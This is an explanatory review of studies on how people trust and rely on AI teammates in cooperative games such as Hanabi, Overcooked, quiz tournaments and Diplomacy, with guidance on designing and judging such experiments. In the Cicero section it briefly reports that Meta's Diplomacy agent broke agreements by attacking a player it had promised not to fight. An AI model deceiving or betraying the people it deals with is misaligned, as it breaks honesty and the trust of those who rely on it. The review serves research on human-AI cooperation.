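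Some inferences led people astray with AI partners. When people in human pairs played a card that no hint had pointed to, the card failed 22% of the time, compared with a predicted 69%. With AI partners, such cards failed 84% of the time, more than the predicted 72%. People may have been applying human conventions that the AI didn't follow.

In 82% of the AI pairs' plays, the literal hints already guaranteed that the card was safe, which leaves no room for a gap. Their near-zero gap is therefore not evidence that AI agents can't communicate this way. Learned agents can also have a large gap. The researchers tested five levels of agents trained with off-belief learning, where the lowest level takes past moves almost literally and each higher level reads more into them. When these agents played with copies of themselves, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest.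 A learned teammate may therefore convey a lot to its partner without words, though these tests don't show whether a person would understand it.

A convention gap is a difference in failure rates, so it doesn't measure game score or the amount of information exchanged. It can arise without an agreed convention, for example if one player tends to hint playable cards and the other has learned to play hinted cards. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some players chatted outside the game. Two very active participants supplied 53% of the human plays with AI partners. Giving every participant equal weight lowers that gap from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

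## Checking whether trust exceeds the partner's skill

Talking agents tend to get higher trust ratings than mute versions of the same agents. One worry is that a language model agent sounds more capable than it is, so people trust it too much. That argument has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. *Fluent talk raises trust.* Researchers need trust ratings for agents that play identically but talk differently.
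2. *The partner plays worse than it sounds.* They need players' estimates of the partner's skill and a separate measurement of that skill.
3. *People therefore follow the partner when they shouldn't.* They need a record of which suggestions were good, which were bad, and which ones the player followed.
4. *The team loses points.* They need to know what the player would have done without the suggestion, and how that would have turned out.

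Evidence that players overrate a partner doesn't establish that they follow its bad ideas. Even when they follow one, they may do no worse as a result, because their own idea may have been no better.

No cooperative-game study appears to have recorded how much people rely on both a language model partner and a reinforcement-learning teammate, so it is unknown whether people over-trust one more than the other. The closest evidence comes from a quiz tournament, experiments with written answers, and the board game Diplomacy.

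### Trust ratings and reliance

A trust rating of 6 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a skill score of 140 points because the two have no common unit. To find out whether trust exceeds skill, researchers have to ask players for a prediction that can be checked, such as how many of the partner's next ten suggestions will be good, or record what players do.

Ratings also depend on how the game went. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* reports that people who won their chess games rated their trust in the AI teammate at 3.36 on average, compared with 2.44 for those who lost or drew. The trust ratings in the construction task have the same problem.

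People who trust an assistant less can rely on it more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with conversational assistants in which people who said they knew more about AI relied more on the advice but trusted the assistant's competence less. They may have followed the advice strategically without thinking highly of it. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have guessed wrong about who relied on the assistant most.

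*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct output. In a game, these become two rates:

over-reliance rate = bad suggestions followed ÷ all bad suggestions

under-reliance rate = good suggestions rejected ÷ all good suggestions

A bad suggestion here is one that would leave the team worse off than the player's own choice. Suppose a cooking partner makes 100 suggestions, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad:

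| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Bad suggestions | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The player followed 30 of the 40 bad suggestions, an over-reliance rate of 75%, and rejected 6 of the 60 good ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. Since they followed 90% of the good suggestions and 75% of the bad ones, they barely told the two apart. They were right 64 times, either following a good suggestion or rejecting a bad one, while following every suggestion would have been right 60 times.

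The overall acceptance rate of 84% does not show any of this, because it would be the same for a player who followed all 60 good suggestions and 24 of the bad ones.

The over-reliance rate also doesn't show how much harm the partner does. If the same player had a partner that made 95 good suggestions and five bad ones, an over-reliance rate of 75% would mean following only about four bad suggestions, so even a careless player could do well.

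### Fluent and confident answers

The 2024 Overcooked study that gave one agent four levels of talkativeness provides the best evidence from games that an agent's talk can raise trust without raising the score. However, the researchers didn't record how often players followed bad advice, so the study can't show whether the extra trust led to over-reliance.

A partner that tells a player where the plates are may earn trust because the information is useful, not because the partner is fluent. *Personalized to Persuade* tested the effect of manner more directly by varying how warm the assistants were and whether they framed their explanations around the user. Neither change affected trust significantly. The neutral assistants may already have been warm enough, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between a friendly partner and a curt one.

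The effect of an explanation on trust may also depend on whether people can compare answers. According to *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's answers whatever kind of explanation came with them, but when they could compare several answers, they trusted those with explanations more. A study in which each person meets both a talking partner and a silent one might therefore find a larger difference in trust than a study in which each person meets only one.

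#### Can people tell when the model is right?

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers included questions on which the model was confident and others on which it wasn't.

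The researchers measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People reached only 59% to 60% with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities reached 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that readers couldn't get from the text.

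Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. They scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy when Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence.

This supports the idea that a language model can sound better than it is. But the same experiments show why overrating a model need not lead to worse answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. When people overruled either of the two models used for these questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Most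 of them didn't know the subject well, so they had no better answer of their own to give up.

#### Confident wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people rely on an answer based on its wording alone. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. Averaged over four languages, they relied on 65% of the strongly worded openings.

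In a separate test, the researchers measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. In English, 11% were wrong for GPT-4o and 38% for a small Llama model. People relied on 66% of strongly worded English answers, so the researchers multiplied each error rate by 66% to estimate the risk that such an answer would be both wrong and relied on. This risk was about 7% for GPT-4o and 25% for the Llama model.

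These figures estimate the share of *all* strongly worded answers that would be wrong and that the person would still rely on. They are comparable to the 30 out of 100 suggestions (30%) in the cooking example, not its 75% over-reliance rate. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones, because participants never saw the answers and so couldn't judge them.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on answers that express neither confidence nor doubt than on strongly worded ones. People might therefore rely on a cooking partner that just says "The soup needs one more onion" as much as on one that insists it is certain.

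#### Advice and plans

People can misjudge a partner by following its wrong advice or by ignoring its correct advice. In an experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), half of a language model's advice was wrong. People who saw the advice made both errors and answered 46.1% of the questions correctly, slightly less than the 50% they would have got by always following it.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested language model agents that are closer to a partner that plans with the player. The agents write a plan for an everyday task and then carry it out. People over-relied on plans that were convincing but wrong. They could also make the result worse by getting involved when the plan was already good.

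HAPLAN's players review a plan before each round in much the same way, and some of the plans contain mistakes. Counting the mistakes players miss and the correct plans they make worse would measure over-reliance and under-reliance in a cooperative game. Guan and colleagues report team scores but neither of these counts.

### What people expect before the partner has done anything

People may overrate a language model before interacting with it. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. A player who expects the others to think further ahead should pick a lower number, and if all the players reason it through fully, they all pick zero.

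The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who picked zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four said they expected the models to cooperate.

ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50. The students had greatly overestimated how far the models would reason, but this didn't hurt them, because any number below 50 beats two players who both pick 50. If a student picks 0, for example, the average is about 33 and the target about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

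The experiment differs considerably from a shared-kitchen task. Its game is competitive, the models are old, and the students didn't talk to them. All the students played against people before the models, so practice may explain part of the difference. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the matching game against people came first, the difference fell from six to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

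High expectations can also make a failure feel worse. Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) had 30 people play a prisoner's dilemma against opponents described as a person, a rule-based program or a language model. People expected more cooperation from the language model and were more disappointed when it did not cooperate. These expectations concerned goodwill rather than skill, but a cooking partner with a good reputation might disappoint people in the same way if it burns the soup.

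### A quiz tournament with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of reliance in a cooperative game. They ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each human team chose two AI teammates for a round, knowing them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

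On bonus questions, the team went through three stages:

1. The people agreed on an answer without help.
2. They saw an answer from each AI teammate, with a confidence score and an explanation.
3. They kept their answer, took one of the AI answers, or gave a new one.

The researchers recorded the first answer, so they could see whether the AI teammates had improved it or made it worse. Studies of real-time kitchen play rarely have such a record.

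| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people's first answer | 42.8% |
| An AI teammate picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on every question | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams gained a great deal from their AI teammates and even did better than someone who could always pick the right AI answer when there was one. Gor and colleagues report rates of 1.7% for over-reliance and 3.9% for under-reliance.

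#### Why the rates look so low

These rates can't be compared with the 75% and 10% in the cooking example because the over-reliance rate covers only questions that people had answered correctly at first. Following a bad suggestion doesn't count if their own answer was also wrong.

Judging by the published counts, the rate also seems to include many questions on which nobody was pushing the team to change its answer. People started with a correct answer in 666 cases, and at least one AI teammate agreed with them in 604. In the other 62, neither agreed, and people gave up their correct answer 12.9% of the time, or in about eight cases. That figure is a better guide to how people respond when their AI teammates contradict them, though it comes from few questions.

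About half of all the under-reliance in the study came from just 31 cases, in which the people had a wrong answer, one AI teammate repeated it, and the other had the right one. The people failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases. This suggests that a second AI teammate can make errors harder to correct when it repeats the person's own mistake.

#### The wrong cues

Gor and colleagues then looked for features of an explanation that predicted whether the answer was right, and compared them with features that predicted whether people would choose it. They tested each feature separately.

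The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%), both as graded by language models. People's choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or shared many words with other text (63%). Pointing to specific evidence was the only quality among the best predictors of both correctness and people's choices.

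The confidence scores weren't much help. Agents used them differently, and when people relied on them to choose between conflicting answers, they were right only slightly more than half the time.

This supports the idea that people can trust an explanation for the wrong reasons. It doesn't show that fluent explanations caused over-reliance, because the researchers didn't vary the explanations experimentally or include an AI teammate that answered without explaining. The tournaments also had no learned teammate, and experienced quiz players may be better at catching wrong answers than Overcooked beginners are at catching bad plans.

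#### Losing trust after visible errors

Over-trust is less of a worry if people stop trusting a partner once it makes mistakes. In another part of the tournaments, any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. AI players were wrong in 29.4% of their attempts, and people in 20.0%.

Teams could mute an AI teammate. In one game, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

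An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. Muted agents continued to offer answers on the bonus questions, so a team that no longer trusted an agent's timing could still use its knowledge.

However, 73% of the muting decisions came later than those of a perfect policy that knew every question in advance. Another 18% came too early, by nearly ten questions on average, so some teams gave up on a useful teammate after a bad start.

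Teams improved with practice. When the two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, people picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. A study with one short round per partner would miss this learning.

How quickly people correct their trust probably depends on how visible the errors are. In a quiz, the moderator announces the right answer, and in Hanabi, the team loses a life as soon as someone misplays a card. In a cooking game, a partner that burns a soup is easy to blame, but players may spend the whole game trusting one that sends them the long way round for every onion.

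### Cicero, a strong player that people didn't fully trust

Fluent talk does not seem to have been enough to win people's trust in Cicero, an AI system Meta built to play Diplomacy. In this game, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Cicero uses a language model to write its messages and a separate system to plan its moves. In its original test in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

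Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won 20 of them. Each game had two to four people, who knew that at least one other player was an AI system. These players marked every message they received that they thought was a lie.

The researchers also asked players to enter their planned moves before the negotiations began. They counted a suggestion as successful persuasion if the player later made the suggested move and it wasn't in the original plan.

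| Measure | Messages from Cicero to people | Messages between people |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient thought the message was a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Sender broke a commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, even though it seems to have broken fewer commitments than they did. The counts of broken commitments are rough because a program detected them, and only about half of the cases it flagged in a check were real. The program was more accurate at detecting persuasion, where about four in five flagged cases were real.

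Cicero's skill also depended little on its messages. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, being able to send messages made no clear difference to how much territory a copy won. Cicero was stronger than the people it talked to, but they were less willing to follow its suggestions than those of a weaker human player.

Diplomacy gives people a good reason for suspicion, however, because only one player can win and allies often betray each other. *AI Deception* (2023) describes games in which Cicero broke agreements, for example by attacking a player it had agreed not to fight. In Overcooked and Hanabi, the partner gains nothing from betrayal, so players mostly need to trust its skill. The Diplomacy results show that fluency doesn't guarantee trust, but they are weak evidence about how people treat a partner who shares their score.

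#### Cicero as an adviser

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a cooperative setting by using Cicero to advise people during the game. In 12 games with 41 players, each player received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, chosen at random each turn.

Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, while experienced players accepted 6.4%. Both groups accepted fewer of the suggested messages (6.3% and 3.4%, respectively).

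These acceptance rates can't show over-reliance because Gu and colleagues didn't label each suggestion as good or bad. They can also misrepresent how much people agreed with the advice, because a player who already planned to make the suggested move has no need to accept it. At the start of a turn, about 80% of the moves novices had in mind already matched Cicero's, and somewhat fewer did by the end.

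Novices who received advice played about as well as experienced players, which suggests that much of the advice was useful. Trusting it too little may therefore have been a bigger problem than trusting it too much, especially among experienced players. Some rejections were probably sensible, though, because Cicero sometimes recommended attacking a player the person wanted as an ally.

### When high trust is justified

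A talking partner may get higher trust ratings because it is a better teammate. The talking version of CoELA got higher trust ratings, but its talk also saved people time, so the ratings alone don't show that the talk had charmed them.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Playing Against the Machine* has a similar pattern. When people could chat before every round, unconditional cooperation best described the play of 40% of those paired with the AI system, compared with 15% of those paired with a human. This was not necessarily naive, because the AI system nearly always started by cooperating and rarely betrayed anyone first. Since people had so few betrayals to respond to, the experiment can't show how many would have kept cooperating with a partner that exploited them.

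Judging a partner by its self-play score can also make deserved trust look excessive. The language model planner in the construction task scored poorly in self-play, so people seemed to trust it too much, but their trust was reasonable given what it helped them do.

Trust should be compared with the partner's value to a person, meaning how much better the pair does than the same person would do with another partner or alone. A partner that plays badly by itself can still make useful suggestions. The quiz agents were wrong about 40% of the time on average, but people who could reject their bad answers did far better with the agents than without them.

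The gap between how competent a partner sounds and how well it plays also changes as models improve. People might now be right to follow a model's suggestions in situations where GPT-3.5's would have been bad, but a stronger model could also justify its remaining mistakes more convincingly.

### Distrust of capable but silent teammates

The opposite error is to trust a learned teammate too little because it doesn't explain its actions. The usual example is the 2021 Hanabi study, in which people preferred a rule-based agent to a learned one. The researchers had expected people to prefer the learned agent because it held the record score for pairs of AI agents that had never played together. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team worked, players who considered themselves experts gave up on the agent more often than other players.

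These players may not have been making a mistake. The agent earned its record in games with other AI agents, and it did no better with people than the rule-based agent did. If its hints didn't mean what people expected, ignoring them was reasonable. To show under-reliance, researchers would have to measure how often people ignored hints that would have led to a successful play.

One of the researchers, Ross Allen, suggested that people would trust the agent more if they could ask it to explain a strange move, even if it played exactly as before. That would help if people had been ignoring good hints, but the explanations could also persuade them to follow bad ones. Ratings would rise in both cases, so researchers would need a record of which hints people followed to tell them apart.

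A silent teammate in Overcooked makes no suggestions, so people can rely on it only by leaving work to it. Studies of learned teammates often include a trust questionnaire, as *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* did after every game, but researchers can also use game logs to see who did what. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports how many dishes the person and the AI partner each delivered. People made a growing share of the deliveries over successive rounds, while the team's overall performance stayed about the same.

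People who take over deliveries may have stopped trusting the AI partner to make them, or may have noticed that it was more useful filling pots. It is equally hard to interpret why players stop passing onions to a teammate, since Biswas and colleagues found that learned teammates often ignore objects people put down for them. Researchers can detect under-reliance from a log of completed jobs only if they also know what the teammate would have done with the work people kept for themselves.

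## Planning or judging a new comparison

In both direct comparisons, people could talk to the language model agent but not to the reinforcement-learning teammate. A new study could test each policy with and without talk, which would give four partners. The table shows invented average team scores for each.

| | Talking | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model policy | 150 | 138 |
| Learned policy | 152 | 140 |

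A study with only the talking language model agent and the silent learned teammate would report a 10-point lead for the language model agent. With all four partners, the explanation changes:

- *Silent against silent* compares the policies alone. The learned one is 2 points ahead.
- *Talking against silent, with the same policy,* gives the value of talk. It is 12 points for each policy.
- *The difference between those two gains* is the interaction between policy and channel. Here it is zero, so talk helps both policies equally.

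*Playing Against the Machine* could test only three of the four combinations of partner and communication: a human with chat, an AI with chat, and an AI without chat. Participants cooperated 76% of the time with a human they could chat with and 49% of the time with an AI they couldn't. The researchers declined to interpret that gap because both the partner and the communication had changed. Without the fourth combination, they also couldn't estimate whether chat matters more with one kind of partner.

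### Giving the learned teammate a voice

A learned policy usually picks one move at a time and has no written plan, so a separate program has to predict what it will do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, tested a teammate-intention predictor in Overcooked with 87 people. They trained a network on recorded games of each learned teammate. During play, the network used the last ten steps to predict the teammate's next three moves, which appeared on the screen as arrows and icons. One group saw these predictions, another saw random ones, and a third saw none.

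All three groups played with the same teammates, but teams shown the real predictions scored significantly higher than teams shown none in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, players could easily divide the work without help. Random predictions didn't raise scores, so the benefit came from the information and not from having arrows on the screen. A learned teammate may therefore be a much weaker partner when its next moves aren't shown.

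For the new study, researchers can predict moves more directly because they have the policy itself. They can copy the current game state and run the policy a few seconds ahead, with a human proxy in the person's place. A language model then turns the next job into a short message, such as "Taking this onion to the left pot", but has no influence on the moves.

The same language model should also word the other partner's messages, so that both partners have the same style. Silent partners should still produce messages, which the program then hides. Otherwise, muting a partner might also change its speed or choices.

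Neither partner should take requests in this design. A language model agent can follow an instruction but the learned policy can't, so allowing requests would give the language model agent two advantages. To measure the effect of requests, researchers can add a fifth partner, a language model agent that announces its moves and follows instructions, and compare it with the one that only announces its moves.

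### Checking that the narration is true

A language model may describe what it expects an agent to do instead of what the agent does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found this with agents in a simulated rescue mission. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. When a move fitted both strategies, GPT-4 tended to assume the agent was clearing rubble. Given only examples of the agent's moves, GPT-4 never recognised the explore-first strategy in these situations. It got 90% right when given the relevant rules from a decision tree that the researchers had fitted to the agent's behaviour.

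In one study, the 29 participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false information, so asking players whether the messages seemed accurate is a poor check.

A better check is to use the game log to record whether the partner did each announced job within, say, five seconds. Researchers should compare the result with a simple guess. If the partner spends 60% of its time fetching onions, a program that always announces "Fetching an onion" will be right about 60% of the time without predicting anything. A program can also raise its accuracy by staying silent when its prediction is uncertain, so the study should report how often each partner spoke as well as how often it was right.

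This check needs games with people. In the Overcooked study, the arrows were less accurate with people than with other programs for seven of ten combinations of teammate and kitchen. In one kitchen, accuracy for the self-play teammate fell from 76% to 60%. An announcement can turn out wrong even if the narrator made no error, because the person may block the route and force the partner to do something else.

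The language model agent's announcements need the same check. If one partner's messages are much less accurate than the other's, the study compares good information with bad, and the interaction no longer shows which policy benefits more from talk.

### Matching speed and interface

The easiest way to let both partners make the same number of moves per second is to use a language model policy that needs no model call during play, such as the programs that Chirra and colleagues had language models write in advance. But the result wouldn't apply to agents that call a model during play.

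If the study is about those agents, the researchers can test the reinforcement-learning teammate twice, once at full speed and once with pauses between jobs that match the language model agent's pauses. The first test compares the complete systems, and the second comes closer to comparing only their decisions. Delaying every move would be a worse match, because the teammate would keep reacting to where the person used to be.

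Researchers should measure latency during the games with people. Liu and colleagues did this for the Hierarchical Language Agent, reporting the delay of each part and of the whole system, separately for practice and scored games.

The messages should appear in the same place and about equally often, and they should be similar in length. The empty message box can stay on the screen in silent rounds so that the kitchen doesn't move or change size. The speed of the game matters too. The study with the arrows ran at five steps a second to give people more time, and the benefit it found might shrink in a faster game.

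### How many people to recruit

For a within-subject comparison of two partners, the number of people needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × variance of the paired difference ÷ effect²

The paired difference is one person's score with one partner minus their score with the other. The effect is the average difference that the study should be able to detect. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size.

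The variance of the difference depends on how much scores vary and how closely a person's scores with the two partners are related:

variance of the paired difference = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1 − correlation)

Suppose scores with each partner have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 6 points. The variance of the difference between the two scores is 2 × 240.25 × 0.5 = 240.25, so *n* is 7.84 × 240.25 ÷ 36, or about 53 people.

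Detecting the interaction takes more people because it is a difference between two differences. If all four scores have the same standard deviation and every pair of scores has the same correlation, the interaction's variance is 480.5, twice that of a single difference. Detecting an interaction of 6 points therefore takes about 105 people. A study with 53 people would miss it about half the time.

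The formula assumes the variance is known, but a t-test estimates it from the data. This difference adds about two people to each total, bringing them to 55 and 107. Rounding 107 up to 108 lets the researchers divide participants equally among four playing orders.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the correlation. For the simple comparison, the formula gives 84 people if the correlation is 0.2 and 21 if it is 0.8. A pilot can provide a rough estimate of the correlation, though an estimate from a very small pilot may be far off.

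The effect size matters even more, since halving it quadruples the number of people needed. Six points is less than a third of a standard soup, and a researcher who cares only about differences of at least half a soup needs about 19 people before the t-test correction. On the same assumptions, detecting HAPLAN's eight-point lead in the third round of Counter Circuit would have required about 30 people, but the study had 12.

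A between-subject design would need about 105 people per partner for the simple comparison, or 210 in all. For the interaction, it would need about 210 per partner, or 840 in all. These sample sizes are the main reason to have everyone play with all four partners, despite the practice effects.

Extra rounds can't replace extra people. If 50 people play four rounds with each partner, the researchers should average each person's rounds separately for each partner or use a statistical model that groups rounds by person. Treating the rounds as 200 independent results per partner would make chance differences look more certain than they are.

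### Practice and order

People should learn the controls before any scored game. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, each participant played two games alone in a kitchen before meeting the AI partners there in random order. Participants will still improve during the scored rounds, so each partner should appear equally often in each position. Four orders are enough:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
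|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model, talking | Language model, silent | Learned, silent | Learned, talking |
| 2 | Language model, silent | Learned, talking | Language model, talking | Learned, silent |
| 3 | Learned, talking | Learned, silent | Language model, silent | Language model, talking |
| 4 | Learned, silent | Language model, talking | Learned, talking | Language model, silent |

Each partner also directly follows every other partner exactly once. This spreads simple order effects, such as a good partner making the next one look worse, across all the partners.

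Even with counterbalancing, one condition can affect the next. Someone who has heard the learned teammate announce its moves may understand it better when it is later silent, which would make talk look less valuable than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing people who met the silent version first with those who met it second, though that comparison has far less statistical power.

Researchers should also decide in advance which rounds count. HAPLAN had no overall lead in the first round and a small one by the third. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, people played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same partner. Pairs of people improved steadily, but scores with a self-play teammate stayed about flat. Reporting only the first or last round can therefore favour a different partner than reporting the average.

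With four rounds of 80 seconds for each partner, the scored games take about 21 minutes. Practice, questionnaires and breaks might bring the session to 45 minutes.

### Several versions of each partner

Training the same method twice can produce teammates of very different quality. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained each of seven methods ten times, with a different random seed each time. In Coordination Ring, agents trained with generated partners averaged 143 points in self-play, with a standard deviation of 64 between training runs. Researchers who used only one run might have picked a teammate three soups better or worse than average.

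Their experiment with 40 people used five training runs per method. Each participant played 35 one-minute rounds, one with each method in each of five kitchens. The researchers hid the methods' names and counterbalanced the order. One weakness is that they tuned their own method's main settings for each kitchen, while the listed settings specific to the rival methods were the same in every kitchen.

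The new study should use several training runs for the learned policy and several independently written programs for the language model policy, because adding participants doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing too few versions. Suppose the average score people get varies between versions of the same policy with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five versions of each policy, the difference between the policies has a standard error of about 6.3 points from this source alone, so a 6-point lead could easily reflect which versions happened to be in the study.

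The effect of talk is less vulnerable to this problem because every version can appear equally often with and without messages. Each version's strengths and weaknesses then largely cancel out when the two conditions are compared.

Researchers should also use the same rule to choose which version of each agent to test. Comparing the best of ten learned teammates with the first program a language model wrote would be unfair. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing AI systems alone first, then with stand-ins for people, and finally with real participants. They warn that language model stand-ins probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety. Researchers can use these early tests to remove broken versions, but shouldn't use them to decide which policy is better for people.

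### People who quit

If people quit because a partner is frustrating, the remaining scores make that partner look better than it is. Suppose 50 people start with each of two partners. With the first, everyone finishes and the average is 100 points. With the second, ten people quit and the other 40 average 110. If the ten would have averaged 40 points, the second partner's average across all 50 people would be 96, so it appears to lead by 10 points when it is actually 4 points worse.

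Researchers should report how many people started and finished with each partner, and why the others left. In a timed game without penalties, they can count the points a team had earned before the person quit as a minimum score for the full round. If the measure is steps to completion, they should first report the share of people who finished, then the average number of steps. This applies to the construction task, where four of five people gave up on the learned partner.

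Exclusions for poor data need separate rules, set before anyone sees the scores. The Overcooked demonstration in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* kept 23 of its 29 participants after removing people who were almost entirely inactive or had left the web page for most of a round. Such rules are sensible, but a person may also stop moving because the partner is doing everything. The study should report exclusions for each partner and check whether including the excluded people changes the result.

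### Blinding when one partner talks

Participants will know whether a partner is talking, but they needn't know which policy it uses. In the CooT study, Wang and colleagues hid the algorithms' names and identified the partners only by colour. The new study can do the same, varying which colour goes with which partner across participants so that a preference for one colour doesn't consistently favour one partner.

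The same language model words all the messages, so a talking partner could have either policy. The instructions shouldn't mention language models or suggest that talking partners are better. After the last game, researchers can ask participants to guess how each partner worked. If many guess correctly, their expectations may have affected the preference and trust ratings.

People may also like a partner just because it sends messages. Adding a partner whose messages contain no useful information, such as "Still cooking!", would test this the way random arrows did. It would make the session longer, so a separate small experiment may be more practical. Such expectations affect team score less than they affect ratings, but people may still play harder with a partner they expect to be good.

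### Recording the exact model

A model's name often doesn't identify the exact version used, because the company running it may update it without changing the name. The researchers should record the dated version, the reasoning setting, the full instructions given to the model and the dates of the sessions, and save every message it wrote. Keeping track of the version is easier when the model's weights can be downloaded, because the researchers can keep a copy.

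A language model agent may use several models. Mangalindan and colleagues' construction robot used GPT-4o mini Transcribe to turn speech into text, GPT-4.1 nano to interpret it and GPT-5.4 nano to plan its moves. A failure to follow an instruction could come from any of these models, so the record should name all three. For a reinforcement-learning teammate, the equivalent record is the training code, the random seed and a copy of the finished network.

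### Software

Researchers can build most of this study with existing tools, but the talking partners will need some extra programming.

The Multi-User Gymnasium can run a Python game inside the participant's browser, so a slow internet connection doesn't delay each move. It can also counterbalance the order of conditions, screen out people with slow connections, record every step and show questionnaires. It has no built-in chat between people and AI partners, so researchers would have to add a message box themselves.

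*NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library that runs the game on a server but hides much of the delay by computing the result of every move the player could make next and sending the results to the browser in advance. It also records response times and saves progress, so a player who loses the connection can continue. The library supports two-player games, including Overcooked. Its example with language models is a single-player game in which a person can ask an assistant for help, so a partner that talks with the player in Overcooked would again need new code.

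ZSC-Eval, the platform used in the CooT study, is built for testing partners in Overcooked. It may be the quickest choice for comparing silent partners in the standard game.

### A checklist for readers

| What to look for | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| How the researchers trained the learned teammate, and how it scores with unfamiliar partners | Treating a win over a weak teammate as a win over reinforcement learning |
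| Whether both partners could talk, and whether both could take requests | Crediting the policy with a benefit that came from communication |
| How often each partner did what it announced | Blaming talk for the effect of false messages |
| Each partner's delay during games with people | Mistaking slow responses for poor decisions |
| The number of people, and whether the analysis groups rounds by person | Treating repeated rounds as independent evidence |
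| Practice before the scored games, and the order of partners | Crediting a partner with the player's own improvement |
| The number of training runs or programs, and how the researchers chose them | Mistaking one lucky version for a better method |
| How many people quit or were excluded with each partner | Averaging only the people who could tolerate a bad partner |
| What participants knew about the partners | Mistaking expectations for a real preference |
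| The exact model version and settings | Applying the result to a different model |
| Separate measures of score, preference, trust and reliance | Treating a popular partner as skilled, or high trust as over-reliance |

Here is an invented abstract to try it on:

> We present ChefTalk, a conversational cooking partner powered by a leading language model. In 480 rounds with 24 participants, teams with ChefTalk scored 18% higher than teams with a self-play agent (p < 0.001). Participants also trusted ChefTalk more. Our results show that conversation makes AI a better teammate.

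The last sentence goes well beyond the evidence. ChefTalk differed from the other partner in its policy as well as its conversation, and the abstract mentions no silent version of ChefTalk. The self-play agent is also a weak baseline unless it trained across many kitchens, so the 18% lead is little evidence about learned teammates in general.

The p-value may be misleading because 24 people supplied all 480 rounds, though 24 people can be enough to detect a large difference. A reader should look in the full paper for an analysis that groups the rounds by person, the order of the partners, and the number of people who quit. The higher trust ratings may be deserved if ChefTalk did help people score more, and they aren't evidence of over-reliance without a record of good and bad suggestions. The paper also needs to name the version of the language model, because "a leading language model" could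 refer to many models.
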